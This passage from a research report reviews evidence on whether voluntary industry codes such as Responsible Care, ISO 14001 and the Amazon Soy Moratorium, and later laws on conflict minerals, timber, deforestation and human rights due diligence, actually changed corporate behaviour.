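That correction assumes that a facility's emissions influence whether it joins but do not otherwise affect whether it obeys the law. Potoski and Prakash argue that American air rules mostly prescribe equipment and record-keeping rather than limit emissions. But a plant that emits more may also have more equipment to maintain and more records to keep. They report that their results hold without this assumption, but the correction then relies on an assumption about how unmeasured influences are distributed. The study provides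 moderate evidence that certification helped, but we should not rely heavily on the figure of 25 days.

Their later review cites research that found ISO 14001 modestly improved environmental performance in several countries, including Japan, Turkey and India. This makes it less likely that the American result was a fluke, though companies in those countries also chose whether to join.

### Responsible Care

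In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later, the main American chemical trade association created Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, whose six codes contained more than 100 management practices. The pollution code told companies to keep reducing waste but did not say by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to verify it. At the time of the paper, the industry association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because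 antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

King and Lenox tracked toxic emissions at 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, giving more weight to more dangerous chemicals and comparing each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Responsible Care members were dirtier than their peers, as we would expect from the invented example if a club has weak checks. But many had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later, so this is weak evidence that companies joined to hide their pollution.

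Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, this gap was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the study, so it could easily miss an effect in either direction.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with selection by using information about a company's other plants. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow to join, and membership also covers its plant in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey does not directly change pollution in Louisiana, so using it helps separate the effect of membership from the Louisiana plant's own circumstances.

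The working paper covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no reduction in pollution per employee on average. In some estimates, membership increased air pollution per employee by 7 to 9%. The version published in 2013 used a larger sample and estimated that membership raised total pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9%.

The method would fail if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana, or moved dirty production there. The difference between the two versions is another reason to doubt the exact size of the increase. But neither version found that the programme reduced pollution, and neither did King and Lenox.

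Responsible Care may have had a wider benefit that these comparisons do not measure. King and Lenox found that the industry as a whole cut emissions faster after 1990, although members improved no faster than before. They suggest that the programme may have directed public attention to non-members. The industry may also have cut emissions faster because the US government began collecting figures on each plant's toxic emissions in 1987, which allowed outsiders to compare plants.

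The industry later added outside verification and a system for disciplining members. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites later research suggesting that these changes helped. That research found that participants had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced the creation of toxic chemicals. This fits the theory that outside checks matter, but the industry changed the programme's leadership at the same time, and companies that accepted the stricter rules may have differed from those that did not.

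### Nuclear operators and the Global Compact

American nuclear companies also faced the risk that one accident would damage them all. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to inspect members' plants and shares its ratings with the industry's chief executives. A poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave its assessments to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

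INPO and Responsible Care both began after a disaster threatened a whole industry, so a shared reputation alone cannot explain why INPO had much stronger checks. INPO could call on a regulator that could close a plant. It also had few members, and their plants were similar, which made them easier to compare than factories making thousands of different chemicals.

American nuclear plants became more reliable in the following decades, but researchers can't easily tell how much INPO contributed, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that nearly all companies in concentrated industries tend to adopt such programmes at the same time, which leaves few non-members for comparison.

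The UN Global Compact has far weaker checks. Its members promise to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and they must publish progress reports. The Compact can remove companies that fail to report, but it does not inspect their conduct. *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash 2015) compared members and non-members among about 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. Members did worse than non-members on costly, fundamental matters and improved only on more superficial ones.

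We would expect this result if companies joined for the UN's good name and made only the cheap changes. The study does not prove that membership made their conduct worse, because companies already facing criticism may have been more likely to join. But it provides no evidence that a public promise alone will lead to costly improvements.

### Powerful buyers and the Amazon Soy Moratorium

Club theory does not explain who would expose a company that cheats or why the company would care. Mayer and Gereffi suggest in *Regulation and Economic Globalization* that private rules work best when a lead firm has power over small suppliers, has a valuable brand and faces organised campaigners. They also expect companies to accept rules more readily when compliance costs little or saves money, as when Walmart installed efficient lighting.

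They support these ideas with examples but do not test them. The killing of dolphins in tuna nets provoked a campaign that led to "dolphin-safe" labels, while less appealing fish got much less protection. The grain traders ADM and Cargill have great power over farmers, but shoppers barely know their brands, so campaigners have less direct influence over them.

Campaigners can sometimes influence such traders through their customers. In 2006 Greenpeace linked soy grown on cleared Amazon land to chicken sold by McDonald's. McDonald's and other food companies pressed the traders, who agreed that July not to buy soy grown on newly deforested land in the Brazilian Amazon. These traders bought about 90% of the region's soy, so a farmer who planted soy on newly deforested land had few other buyers.

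The moratorium was also fairly easy to enforce, because satellites could show both the clearing and the crop that followed. Many farmers could expand onto old cattle pasture, which made compliance cheap. *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs et al., 2015) found that nearly 30% of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest in the two years before the agreement, compared with about 1% by 2014.

That fall does not show how much forest the moratorium saved. Farmers could plant soy on old pasture and clear forest for cattle instead, and Brazil strengthened its own forest enforcement in the same period. In *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020) tried to isolate the moratorium's effect with an extended difference-in-differences method. They compared Amazon land suitable for soy with unsuitable land, before and after the agreement, then subtracted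 the same comparison for the neighbouring Cerrado savanna, which the moratorium did not cover.

The study estimates that the moratorium prevented 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation between 2006 and 2016, with a margin of error of 9,000. Even the low end of that range is a large area.

If some soy farmers moved to the Cerrado instead, the comparison would overstate the benefit. The moratorium also relied on public satellite data and land records, so private buyers did not achieve the result alone.

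The traders' joint refusal to buy made the moratorium effective, but it also exposed them to legal attack. In August 2025 Brazil's competition authority ordered them to suspend the agreement because it suspected that competitors were colluding over whom to buy from. Courts and the authority's tribunal then delayed the order. The soy-growing state of Mato Grosso had also passed a law withdrawing tax breaks from companies that joined agreements stricter than Brazilian law. The law took effect in January 2026, and that month ABIOVE, the association of the largest traders, announced that it was leaving the moratorium.

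### Do private rules need a strong state?

Tim Bartley argues that what a private rule achieves depends largely on local law and politics. In Quack's account of his work, standard-setters often treat the places where goods are made as empty spaces, although many domestic rules already apply there. Auditors tend to demand more where regulators are strong and campaigners can act freely. Where a private standard conflicts with domestic rules, for example over Indigenous land or independent unions, Bartley expects the domestic rules to prevail.

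Quack thinks the argument may generalise too far from two countries and two industries, since other studies found governments adapting their rules to private standards. Evidence from earlier regimes is also mixed on whether voluntary rules work better where the state is strong. Nike's suppliers scored higher in countries with a stronger rule of law, but one Brazilian study found that forest certification helped most where the state was weak.

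Government oversight can make companies more likely to keep their voluntary commitments. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through on a commitment to regulate themselves when inspectors closely monitored them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so when they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions.

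This seems to conflict with the evidence from Gap, whose suppliers improved only after it threatened to withdraw orders. But Gap's suppliers had to pass the next audit to avoid the penalty, whereas a facility that escapes a penalty by making a promise may have little reason left to improve. Facilities under threat may also have had worse problems that the data did not capture.

Short and Toffel also found that facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to keep their commitments. By contrast, Potoski and Prakash's ISO 14001 estimate was smaller for facilities with perfect records, at 6.5 points against 7.7, which is at most slight evidence that weaker performers gained more. Their review also cites an Indian programme that rated paper mills and reduced pollution at the dirtiest ones but not the cleanest. Poor performers may therefore improve when outsiders measure their results,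 even if their own promises are unreliable.

Regulators can weaken a voluntary programme by rewarding its members with less scrutiny. The US Environmental Protection Agency promised no special treatment to companies that joined its 33/50 programme for reducing toxic emissions. Yet Innes and Sam found, according to Potoski and Prakash's review, that inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for other companies. Fewer inspections make it easier for members to cheat, though they might be a sensible reward for cleaner companies.

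### Do voluntary rules ward off law?

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) reports experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Learning that companies had adopted a fairly modest voluntary programme made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

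Because the researchers controlled what participants learned, the experiments are good evidence that voluntary programmes can reduce demand for regulation. They do not show that such programmes have prevented legislation, because in a real dispute campaigners can point out a programme's weaknesses and an accident can quickly change public opinion.

Responsible Care's history suggests that industries understand this advantage. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite Givel, who used formerly confidential industry documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. Such documents can show what companies wanted, but not whether lawmakers would otherwise have acted.

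Mayer and Gereffi argue that a company that already pays to meet a private standard may want the law to impose the same costs on its competitors. They say Nike and Gap have this incentive because many of their rivals have no well-known brand to protect. In 2010, Walmart, Tesco, H&M, Gap and other buyers supported stronger labour rules in Bangladesh, including a large rise in the minimum wage. But the government acted largely because of pressure from workers' groups, so the buyers' support does not show that their codes led to the law.

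Governments can also build on private rules. Mayer and Gereffi cite organic food, where states standardised the labels, and expect stronger public regulation in developing countries to reinforce private rules rather than replace them.

Both views may be right in different circumstances. If a whole industry adopts a weak rule, the public may think the problem is solved, and no company is at a competitive disadvantage that a law would remove. If only some companies adopt a costly rule, they have a reason to want a law that binds their competitors too. This explanation would fit the experiments, but nobody has tested it across many industries.

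### The conditions compared

The ratings below reflect how well the evidence separates each condition from other causes, and whether it comes from more than one industry.

| Condition | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can detect breaches | Pollution fell in Gujarat's randomised trial of independent audits; satellites exposed breaches of the soy moratorium | Strong, though the Gujarat audits were compulsory |
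| Being caught costs more than complying | Gap's suppliers improved under threat; Christmann and Taylor found that expected penalties affected compliance in China | Fairly strong |
| Members gain a benefit that others lack | Potoski and Prakash found better legal compliance under ISO 14001 | Moderate for ISO 14001, but Responsible Care offered a good name without reducing pollution |
| Buyers have power over suppliers and brands to protect | The soy moratorium; Mayer and Gereffi's examples | Moderate, because these cases had other advantages too |
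| Campaigners keep up the pressure | The soy moratorium; wage rises after Indonesia's anti-sweatshop campaigns | Moderate, because governments also acted |
| Regulators watch closely | Short and Toffel's study of American facilities; INPO's link to the nuclear regulator | Moderate, because nobody assigned the scrutiny at random |
| The local state is capable and protects rights | Bartley's fieldwork in Indonesia and China; Nike's audit scores | Mixed, because some forest certification worked better where the state was weak |
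| Compliance is cheap | Soy farmers could use old pasture; registrars carry out trademark rulings | Moderate, but cheap rules may also change little |

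## What happened when rules on conflict minerals and timber became law?

A law can bind companies that would never join a voluntary regime. Turning a voluntary standard into a legal duty is known as hardening. In minerals and timber, it changed what companies bought more clearly than it reduced harm at the source. After the United States passed a law on conflict minerals, many buyers avoided the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo altogether, and most studies link the law to more violence there, especially around gold mines. Timber laws seem to have cut illegal imports into the countries that passed them, but other countries bought much of the illegal wood. The EU has twice postponed a broader law on deforestation, which is due to apply from 30 December 2026.

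### Three kinds of legal duty

A disclosure law makes a company report what it knows about its materials but lets it keep buying them. A ban prohibits trade in goods from illegal sources, such as wood from illegally cut trees. A due diligence law makes the company investigate its suppliers and act on the risks it finds. The authorities can then punish a careless importer without proving that a particular plank came from an illegally cut tree, which is often impossible once the wood has crossed several borders. Many laws combine two of these approaches.

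All three laws depend on private schemes because officials in Washington or Brussels cannot inspect mines in Congo or forests in Borneo, and a phone maker may be many suppliers away from the mine. Companies therefore rely on the certificates, audits and tracing systems that voluntary regimes had already developed.

### Section 1502, smelters and tags

Section 1502 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from Congo and its neighbours. A company that reports to the American financial regulator, the SEC, must find out whether its products need these minerals and where they came from. If they may have come from the region, it must investigate further and report whether they benefited armed groups. The law requires only disclosure, even if a company discovers it has paid for a militia's minerals. The SEC completed its rule in 2012, and companies filed their first reports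 in 2014.

Most of the checking happens at smelters. Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*, explain that nobody can determine where ore came from once a smelter has melted and refined it. The Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry programme, therefore audits smelters and publishes a list of those that pass.

The smelter in turn needs evidence from the mine. Under ITSCI, the main tagging scheme in Central Africa, workers seal each bag of ore with a numbered tag, and traders record the number as the bag moves towards export. The scheme is weakest at the point of tagging, because a corrupt official can put a genuine tag on ore from another mine. Global Witness alleged in 2022 that this was happening on a large scale, which ITSCI denied. Gold is even harder to trace, because a smuggler can carry a valuable amount in a pocket.

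The reports did make the trade more visible. Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin (2025), in *Supply Chain Due Diligence*, count 1,041 smelters and refiners of tin, tantalum and tungsten that companies named in the first years of reporting, compared with about 180 publicly known before. They put the cost to a company at €30,000 to €70,000 a year once its systems were in place, though setting up those systems cost several hundred thousand dollars.

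But many companies still don't know where their minerals come from. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes for Congress, sampled 100 of the 1,017 reports filed in 2023. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) estimates that 62% of the companies that investigated further could not determine the source.

Enforcement has also been weak. In 2017 SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the further investigation. People in the industry later told GAO that some companies might be filing incomplete reports, or none, because they did not expect the SEC to act, according to *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*. In an earlier review, GAO warned that Congress lacked information on the accuracy of the private audits that some companies file.

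### How a boycott could increase violence

Congress hoped to weaken armed groups by cutting their income from mining. Many companies found it easier to stop buying from the whole region than to work out which mines did not fund armed groups. Congo produced about 15% of the world's tantalum and far less of its tin, tungsten and gold, so companies could buy elsewhere. In April 2011, a coalition of electronics companies stopped buying from smelters that could not prove their minerals were conflict-free. A Malaysian smelter that had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin then stopped buying it. Congo's president had also banned small-scale mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, probably in response to the American law.

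Parker and Vadheim's 2014 draft of *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* explains how this could backfire. A militia that controls a mine can act like a "stationary bandit", taxing the miners and protecting them from other armed groups so that they keep producing. If the mine loses its buyers, the militia has less reason to protect anyone. It can loot the villages instead, or fight another group for a gold mine, since smugglers still buy gold. Miners who lose their jobs may also turn to crime or join a militia.

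The published version, *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (Parker and Vadheim, 2017), found that looting of civilians increased and battles shifted towards gold-mining areas. *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) repeated the analysis with three more years of data and 2,282 mines instead of 659. It used difference-in-differences to compare 27 territories that the American law or the Congolese ban targeted with 43 others in eastern Congo.

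Before the law, the average targeted territory had a 12.7% chance of at least one battle in a given month. Stoop and colleagues estimate that every ten gold mines added 1.2 percentage points to that chance after the law passed. For a territory with the average number of gold mines, 46.8, the increase was 5.6 points (1.2 × 4.68), or 44%. The same calculation gives increases of 51% for looting and 28% for violence against civilians. These increases are associated with gold mines, and none of the three kinds of violence rose significantly in territories without them.

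| Study | Place and years | Groups compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | Eastern Congo, 2004–2012 | Targeted and other territories, before and after July 2010 | More looting; battles moved towards gold |
| Stoop and colleagues | Eastern Congo, 2004–2015 | The same, with more mines | Battles up 44% with an average number of gold mines |
| GAO | Eastern Congo, 2004–2022 | The same, over a longer period | No fall in violence; spread around gold mines |
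| Baik and colleagues | Africa, 2010–2019 | Mining and other regions, in covered and other countries, before and after 2014 | About 35% less conflict in covered mining regions |

*The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026) found that the chance of a violent event rose by 69% in targeted territories with an average number of gold mines. It found no consistent effect around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. The paper uses the same data, period and method as the GAO publication, so it is not independent support for GAO. The studies in the first three rows of the table also treat the American law and Congo's own mining ban as one policy, so they cannot show how much harm American buyers would have caused alone.

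### Infant deaths

The loss of income may have done more harm than the fighting. In *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights*, Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016) used mothers' survey reports of births and deaths between 2007 and 2013. They compared villages in the targeted zone within 20 kilometres of a tin, tantalum or tungsten mine with villages in the zone farther from such a mine, and with villages near similar mines outside the zone. They estimate that the policy raised infant deaths from 60 to 146 per 1,000 births.

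Parker and colleagues found no increase in infant deaths near gold mines, which the boycott hardly affected, but they did find one near mines that no armed group had controlled. Both results suggest that lost income was the cause, and the survey suggests that mothers near the boycotted mines went without health goods such as bed nets. Parker and colleagues calculate that the law would have had to prevent 116 armed clashes near a village during an infant's first year to offset the extra risk.

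The estimate may be too high. Infant deaths fell near mines outside the targeted zone, and some of the lost tin exports moved to Katanga province, most of which lay outside the zone. If the boycott brought extra business to villages there, the estimate counts their gain as part of the targeted villages' loss. The data also end in 2013, before companies had filed any reports.

### Did things improve later?

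Defenders of section 1502 reply that these studies mostly capture the disruption before the tracing systems worked. Baik and colleagues therefore measured changes from 2014, when reporting began, and found that conflict in the covered countries' mining regions fell by about 35% relative to other regions. In eastern Congo, conflict fell where tin, tantalum and tungsten mines were common, but there was weak evidence that it rose around gold. More companies bought from a smelter once it had passed its audit, and companies were more likely to use audited smelters when more people downloaded their reports.

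Rockmore and colleagues object that a comparison starting in 2010 leaves out the peaceful period before the law, since buyers began to withdraw as soon as it passed. If violence had risen from 100 before the law to 150 by 2013, a 35% fall would bring it to about 98. The law would then look like a success when violence had only returned to its old level. Baik and colleagues' main result also concerns large industrial mines across ten countries, whereas the critics studied small-scale mines in eastern Congo. Audits could have made some mines safer after 2014, and the law could still have done more harm than good overall.

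Campaigners have also pointed to better-governed mines. A 2014 report that Parker and colleagues cite found no armed groups or Congolese soldiers at 67% of the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines surveyed. Before the law, armed men were regularly present at about half of all mines. This suggests progress at the surveyed sites, but surveyors may have reached the safer mines more easily, and the groups that left may have moved to gold mines. Stoop and colleagues add that armed groups also earned money from charcoal, cannabis and palm oil, and that disputes over land and power had started most of the fighting.

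GAO found no sign that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo or neighbouring countries by 2022. The SEC disputed some of GAO's methods, but GAO's adjustments did not materially change the findings. The evidence that the law failed to bring peace is therefore fairly strong, but the size of any lasting harm is less certain.

### Minerals that took another route

Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin report that exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten from Congo and its neighbours fell by 76% after the law. Exports to countries other than the United States fell too, because smelters everywhere wanted to keep American customers.

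Some of the minerals reached those customers anyway. The share of the region's exports going to "legal havens", places where laws make it hard to see who owns or trades what, rose by 15.7 percentage points. These havens also sold more to countries where American companies had suppliers. Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin attribute about 24% of the fall in exports to this diversion, though elsewhere they give the 24% as a share of all the trade, which would be a different amount. Prices at the mines dropped by about 16%, so miners earned less and traders who hid the minerals' origin could pay less for them.

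Relaxing the rule may not undo such changes. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank and the Huawei Shock* (2025) finds that the market stayed rigid after enforcement eased, until a surge in demand in 2019 forced buyers to find new suppliers. In June 2026 the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked the president to end the reporting requirements, or at least revise or waive them. A repeal bill had passed the committee 30 to 24 in January and reached the House calendar in March, according to WTFVote's *To amend the Securities Exchange Act of 1934* (2026).

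The EU's minerals regulation works differently. Since January 2021, it has required companies that import more than a set yearly volume of the same four minerals or their metals to investigate their suppliers and have an outside auditor check that work. It applies to conflict areas anywhere in the world, which gives importers less reason to avoid one region. But it does not cover companies that import finished goods such as phones, and it leaves penalties to national authorities. Its effect on violence is hard to measure, because it has no single target region and the American rule had already changed the trade.

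### Bans on illegal timber

The Lacey Act is an American law from 1900 that bans trade in illegally taken wildlife. In 2008 Congress extended it to timber and other plants, making it an offence to import or sell wood harvested in breach of foreign law. Importers must declare the species and the country of harvest. Penalties depend on what the company knew and whether it took "due care", but the government can seize illegal wood even from an innocent buyer.

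The EU Timber Regulation, which has applied since March 2013, bans illegal timber and requires due diligence. The company that first puts timber on the EU market must collect information on its origin, assess the risk that it is illegal and reduce that risk. Later buyers only need to record whom they bought from and sold to.

Large penalties have been rare. The guitar maker Gibson agreed to pay $300,000 in 2012 to end a Lacey Act investigation. In 2016 a court ordered the flooring retailer Lumber Liquidators to pay more than $13 million in a case involving flooring that Chinese factories had made from oak from the Russian Far East. In Britain, the first prosecution under the EU regulation came more than four years after it took effect and ended in a £5,000 fine over a sideboard. Enforcement also varied greatly between EU countries. Even so, a few large cases may influence many importers,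 since none can be sure of escaping inspection.

The economist Jeffrey Prestemon (2015) found that the 2008 amendment reduced the quantity and raised the price of American hardwood lumber and plywood imports from several of the sources most likely to include illegal wood. The American housing market was collapsing at the time, which would also have reduced imports, but weak demand should have lowered prices. The higher prices therefore suggest that the housing collapse does not fully explain the drop in imports.

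Alison Hoare (2015), in a report for the research institute Chatham House, found that the share of illegal timber in international trade had not fallen over the previous decade, mainly because demand had grown in countries with weaker controls. Cleaner imports in the American and European markets were not enough to reduce that share. About half of the trade in illegal wood products went to China, which did not ban the purchase of illegal timber until 2020. It is unclear whether the American and European laws pushed wood towards China, since Chinese demand was rising anyway.

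Traders could also avoid stricter authorities by importing timber through another EU country. After authorities in several countries decided that importers could not show Myanmar teak to be legal, traders brought it in through Croatia and moved it on to other member states, according to a 2020 investigation by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. Only the first importer had to investigate the wood's origin, so the whole system was no stricter than the country with the weakest checks.

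### The EU Deforestation Regulation

The EU Deforestation Regulation, adopted in 2023, goes beyond illegal logging to cover coffee, cocoa, palm oil, cattle, soy, wood, rubber and many products made from them. Crido's *The Commission is working on specifying the EUDR provisions* explains that a company may sell these goods in the EU, or export them from it, only if they are deforestation-free, legal in the country of production and covered by a due diligence statement or simplified declaration. "Deforestation-free" mainly means that nobody cleared forest for them after 2020, legally or illegally. Importers generally have to supply the coordinates of the land where the goods were produced, which authorities can compare with satellite images.

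The regulation also deals with the uneven checks that weakened its predecessor. Each year, national authorities must check at least 1% of the companies that source from low-risk countries, 3% for standard-risk countries and 9% for high-risk ones. The maximum fine must be at least 4% of a company's yearly turnover in the EU.

None of these duties applied by early December 2026. They were due to apply from 30 December 2024, but the EU granted a 12-month delay, as Paper First's *Clarity and predictability to ensure a smooth entry into application* describes, and then another in December 2025. The regulation will now apply from 30 December 2026, or from 30 June 2027 for small and micro businesses. EY (2026) notes that the later date does not cover products that already fell under the Timber Regulation.

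The second delay came with lighter duties. Under the amended rules, small producers in low-risk countries file a single simplified declaration, according to the European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments*. Companies further down the supply chain no longer file statements, though the larger ones must register. The European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026) proposed further simplification in May, and in July the Commission updated the product list and the rules for the online filing system, according to CDE Almería (2026).

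The delays gave companies and officials time to prepare, but they also penalised companies that had paid for tracing systems early. Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) reported in October that major palm oil companies risked violating the law. Even if the checks work well, a trader can send soy from old farmland to Europe and soy from newly cleared land elsewhere. Europeans would then buy cleaner goods without saving much forest. The law would protect more forest if traders found it cheaper to apply one standard to all their suppliers, as smelters did to keep their American customers.

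### What a private certificate counts for

None of these laws treats a private certificate as proof that a company has obeyed, but they give it different uses.

| Law | Main duty | Use of a private certificate or audit |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1502 | Disclose | Helps the company trace its minerals, but it must still file |
| EU minerals regulation | Investigate | Evidence that all its smelters comply can excuse an importer of metals from its own outside audit |
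| Lacey Act | Do not trade in illegal wood | Can help to show due care, but does not make illegal wood legal |
| EU Timber Regulation | Ban, and investigate | One piece of evidence when assessing risk |
| EU Deforestation Regulation | Ban, and investigate | One piece of evidence, alongside the coordinates and other required information |

The EU minerals regulation gives private audits the most weight, and the Commission can formally recognise the schemes behind them. This is practical because a few hundred smelters handle most of the metal, so one good audit can serve many importers. Timber does not pass through a similarly small number of processors.

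The timber laws give more weight to some government documents. Under the EU Timber Regulation, wood with an export licence from a country that has a timber agreement with the EU automatically counts as legal. Indonesia began issuing these licences in 2016. The EU negotiates these agreements and can suspend them, but it does not control the FSC or its auditors.

Certification requirements may also differ from those of the law. An FSC label can appear on a product that mixes certified wood with other fibre, but the Deforestation Regulation applies to every plot of land that supplied the product. The regulation's preamble states that certification should not replace a company's own responsibility. If it did, importers would have little reason to look beyond the label, and producers would have more reason to seek a lenient auditor. American rules had created a similar incentive by giving legal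 force to credit ratings.

Producers who have already paid for certification object that they now have to prove much the same things twice. This is hardest on smallholders, who can least afford to keep another set of records. But certification can still help them sell to Europe, because an importer that has to collect maps, permits and supplier records will often prefer a producer whose auditor has already asked for them.

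## Do due diligence laws change companies more than voluntary codes did?

The minerals and timber laws cover a few goods, whereas general due diligence laws make large companies look for human rights abuses throughout their business. These laws bind companies that never adopted a code, and French courts have begun to enforce them. So far, the laws have had a clearer effect on what companies write than on how workers are treated. An American ban on goods from Xinjiang has stopped thousands of shipments, but the region's textile industry has kept growing. In 2026 the EU cut back its due diligence law before any company had to comply with it, and Germany plans to cut back its own.

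### From guiding principles to statute

In 2003 a UN expert body drafted rules that would have placed human rights duties directly on companies. Business groups and many governments objected, and the UN's human rights commission did not adopt them. The UN then asked John Ruggie, a political scientist at Harvard, to find an approach that governments would accept. Ruggie's work led to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The principles say that states must protect human rights, companies should respect them, and victims need a remedy, but create no new legal duties.

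Their most influential idea is human rights due diligence, in which a company looks for harm that its own operations and business partners cause or might cause, acts on what it finds, checks whether the action worked and reports publicly. A company can meet this standard and still have a supplier that abuses workers, because the standard requires effort rather than results. That made the idea easier for businesses to accept, but it also makes laws based on it hard to enforce, because somebody has to judge whether the company tried hard enough.

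Britain made part of due diligence mandatory in 2015 by requiring companies to report. France went further after the Rana Plaza collapse, passing a law in 2017 that requires companies to act on their due diligence plans. Germany first set a voluntary target in 2016 for at least half of companies with more than 500 employees to carry out due diligence by 2020. When a government survey found that only 13 to 17% did, parliament passed a due diligence law in 2021. The EU's 2024 Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires every member state to pass such a law.

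| | UK Modern Slavery Act 2015 | French vigilance law 2017 | German supply chain act | EU directive, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies doing business in the UK with turnover of at least £36 million | Companies with over 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide | Companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany | EU companies with 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover; foreign ones with €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
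| Main duty | Publish a yearly statement on slavery | Publish and carry out a yearly vigilance plan | Assess risks, prevent and remedy harm, run a complaints procedure | Find, prevent and remedy harm, including at business partners |
| Who enforces | The government, through the courts | Courts, when campaigners, unions or victims sue | A federal agency, BAFA | National authorities |
| Penalty | A court order to publish, but no direct fine | Court orders and damages | Fines of up to 2% of turnover for the largest companies | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
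| Status, December 2026 | In force | In force | In force, but barely enforced | States must pass laws by July 2028; duties start in 2029 |

### What companies did differently

Like the UN Global Compact, Britain's Modern Slavery Act requires companies to report but doesn't provide for inspections. A company can comply by stating that it has done nothing about slavery. Even so, an independent review for the government estimated in 2019 that about 40% of the companies covered were not complying. Ministers had never used their power to seek a court order forcing a company to comply.

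The French law has done more, though slowly. In 2018 Kosan Kozmetik, the Turkish subsidiary of the cosmetics company Group Rocher, dismissed 132 workers who had joined a union. After an internal audit, the company settled with 72 of them, according to Clifford Chance's *French court awards first-ever damages under the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026). Two campaign groups, the union and 81 former employees sued in France. In March 2026 a Paris court found that the parent company had failed in its duty and awarded very small damages. World March of Women (2026) called the ruling "a partial victory".

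The case matters because a parent company had to pay for a breach of union rights, which factory audits have done little to protect. But the judgment came about eight years after the dismissals, and the small damages give other companies little reason to change. Group Rocher owned the Turkish company, so the case is weaker evidence about independent suppliers, over which a buyer has less control.

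The other major French ruling of 2026 concerned the oil company TotalEnergies. Campaign groups and French local authorities gave it formal notice in 2019, a step the law requires before a lawsuit, asking it to address the climate risks of its business and cut its emissions in line with the Paris Agreement. In June 2026 the court held that vigilance plans must cover emissions from customers burning the company's fuel. It gave TotalEnergies six months to revise its plan, and the company has appealed, according to Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026).

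TotalEnergies had published six vigilance plans by the time of the hearing, as Hausfeld's *A hot summer for climate due diligence* notes. The court has so far ordered the company to write a better plan but has not ordered it to cut emissions. Columbia Law School's *Recognizing Scope 3, Reserving the Remedy* explains that judges have yet to decide how closely they will examine the measures in the new plan. If they check only that the plan mentions these emissions, the company could win without changing its business.

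Debevoise adds that the court used the company's own disclosures as evidence against it. Public promises can therefore matter more once a law exists. The Equator banks mostly risked embarrassment if they broke theirs, but a company covered by the French law may have to explain its promises to a judge.

Evidence on Germany's due diligence act is mostly anecdotal. *Antrag 62/I/2026* (2026), a motion by the Berlin branch of the Social Democrats (SPD), credits the act with helping lorry drivers in Germany recover unpaid wages and helping American unions resist employers' attempts to keep them out. The party supports the act, and these examples do not show how often the act helps.

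A better test would compare German companies just above the 1,000-employee threshold with those just below it, much as Amengual and Distelhorst compared factories on either side of Gap's pass mark. This comparison could still miss part of the law's effect, because covered companies often write the same requirements into contracts with smaller suppliers.

### Stopping goods at the border

Under a due diligence law, an authority or victim usually has to show that a company did too little. The US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which took effect in June 2022, instead puts the burden of proof on the importer. Customs officers presume that forced labour went into any goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China, or by a company on a US government list. They can keep those goods out without proving that a particular worker was forced to make them.

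To bring the goods in, an importer must disprove the presumption with "clear and convincing" evidence. Troutman Pepper Locke's *High-Voltage Enforcement* (2026) explains that this typically means tracing every input back to the raw material and showing that no stage involved forced labour. *New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026) says that a gap in one supplier's records can defeat the whole claim. Importers can also try to show that the goods have no connection with Xinjiang or a listed company.

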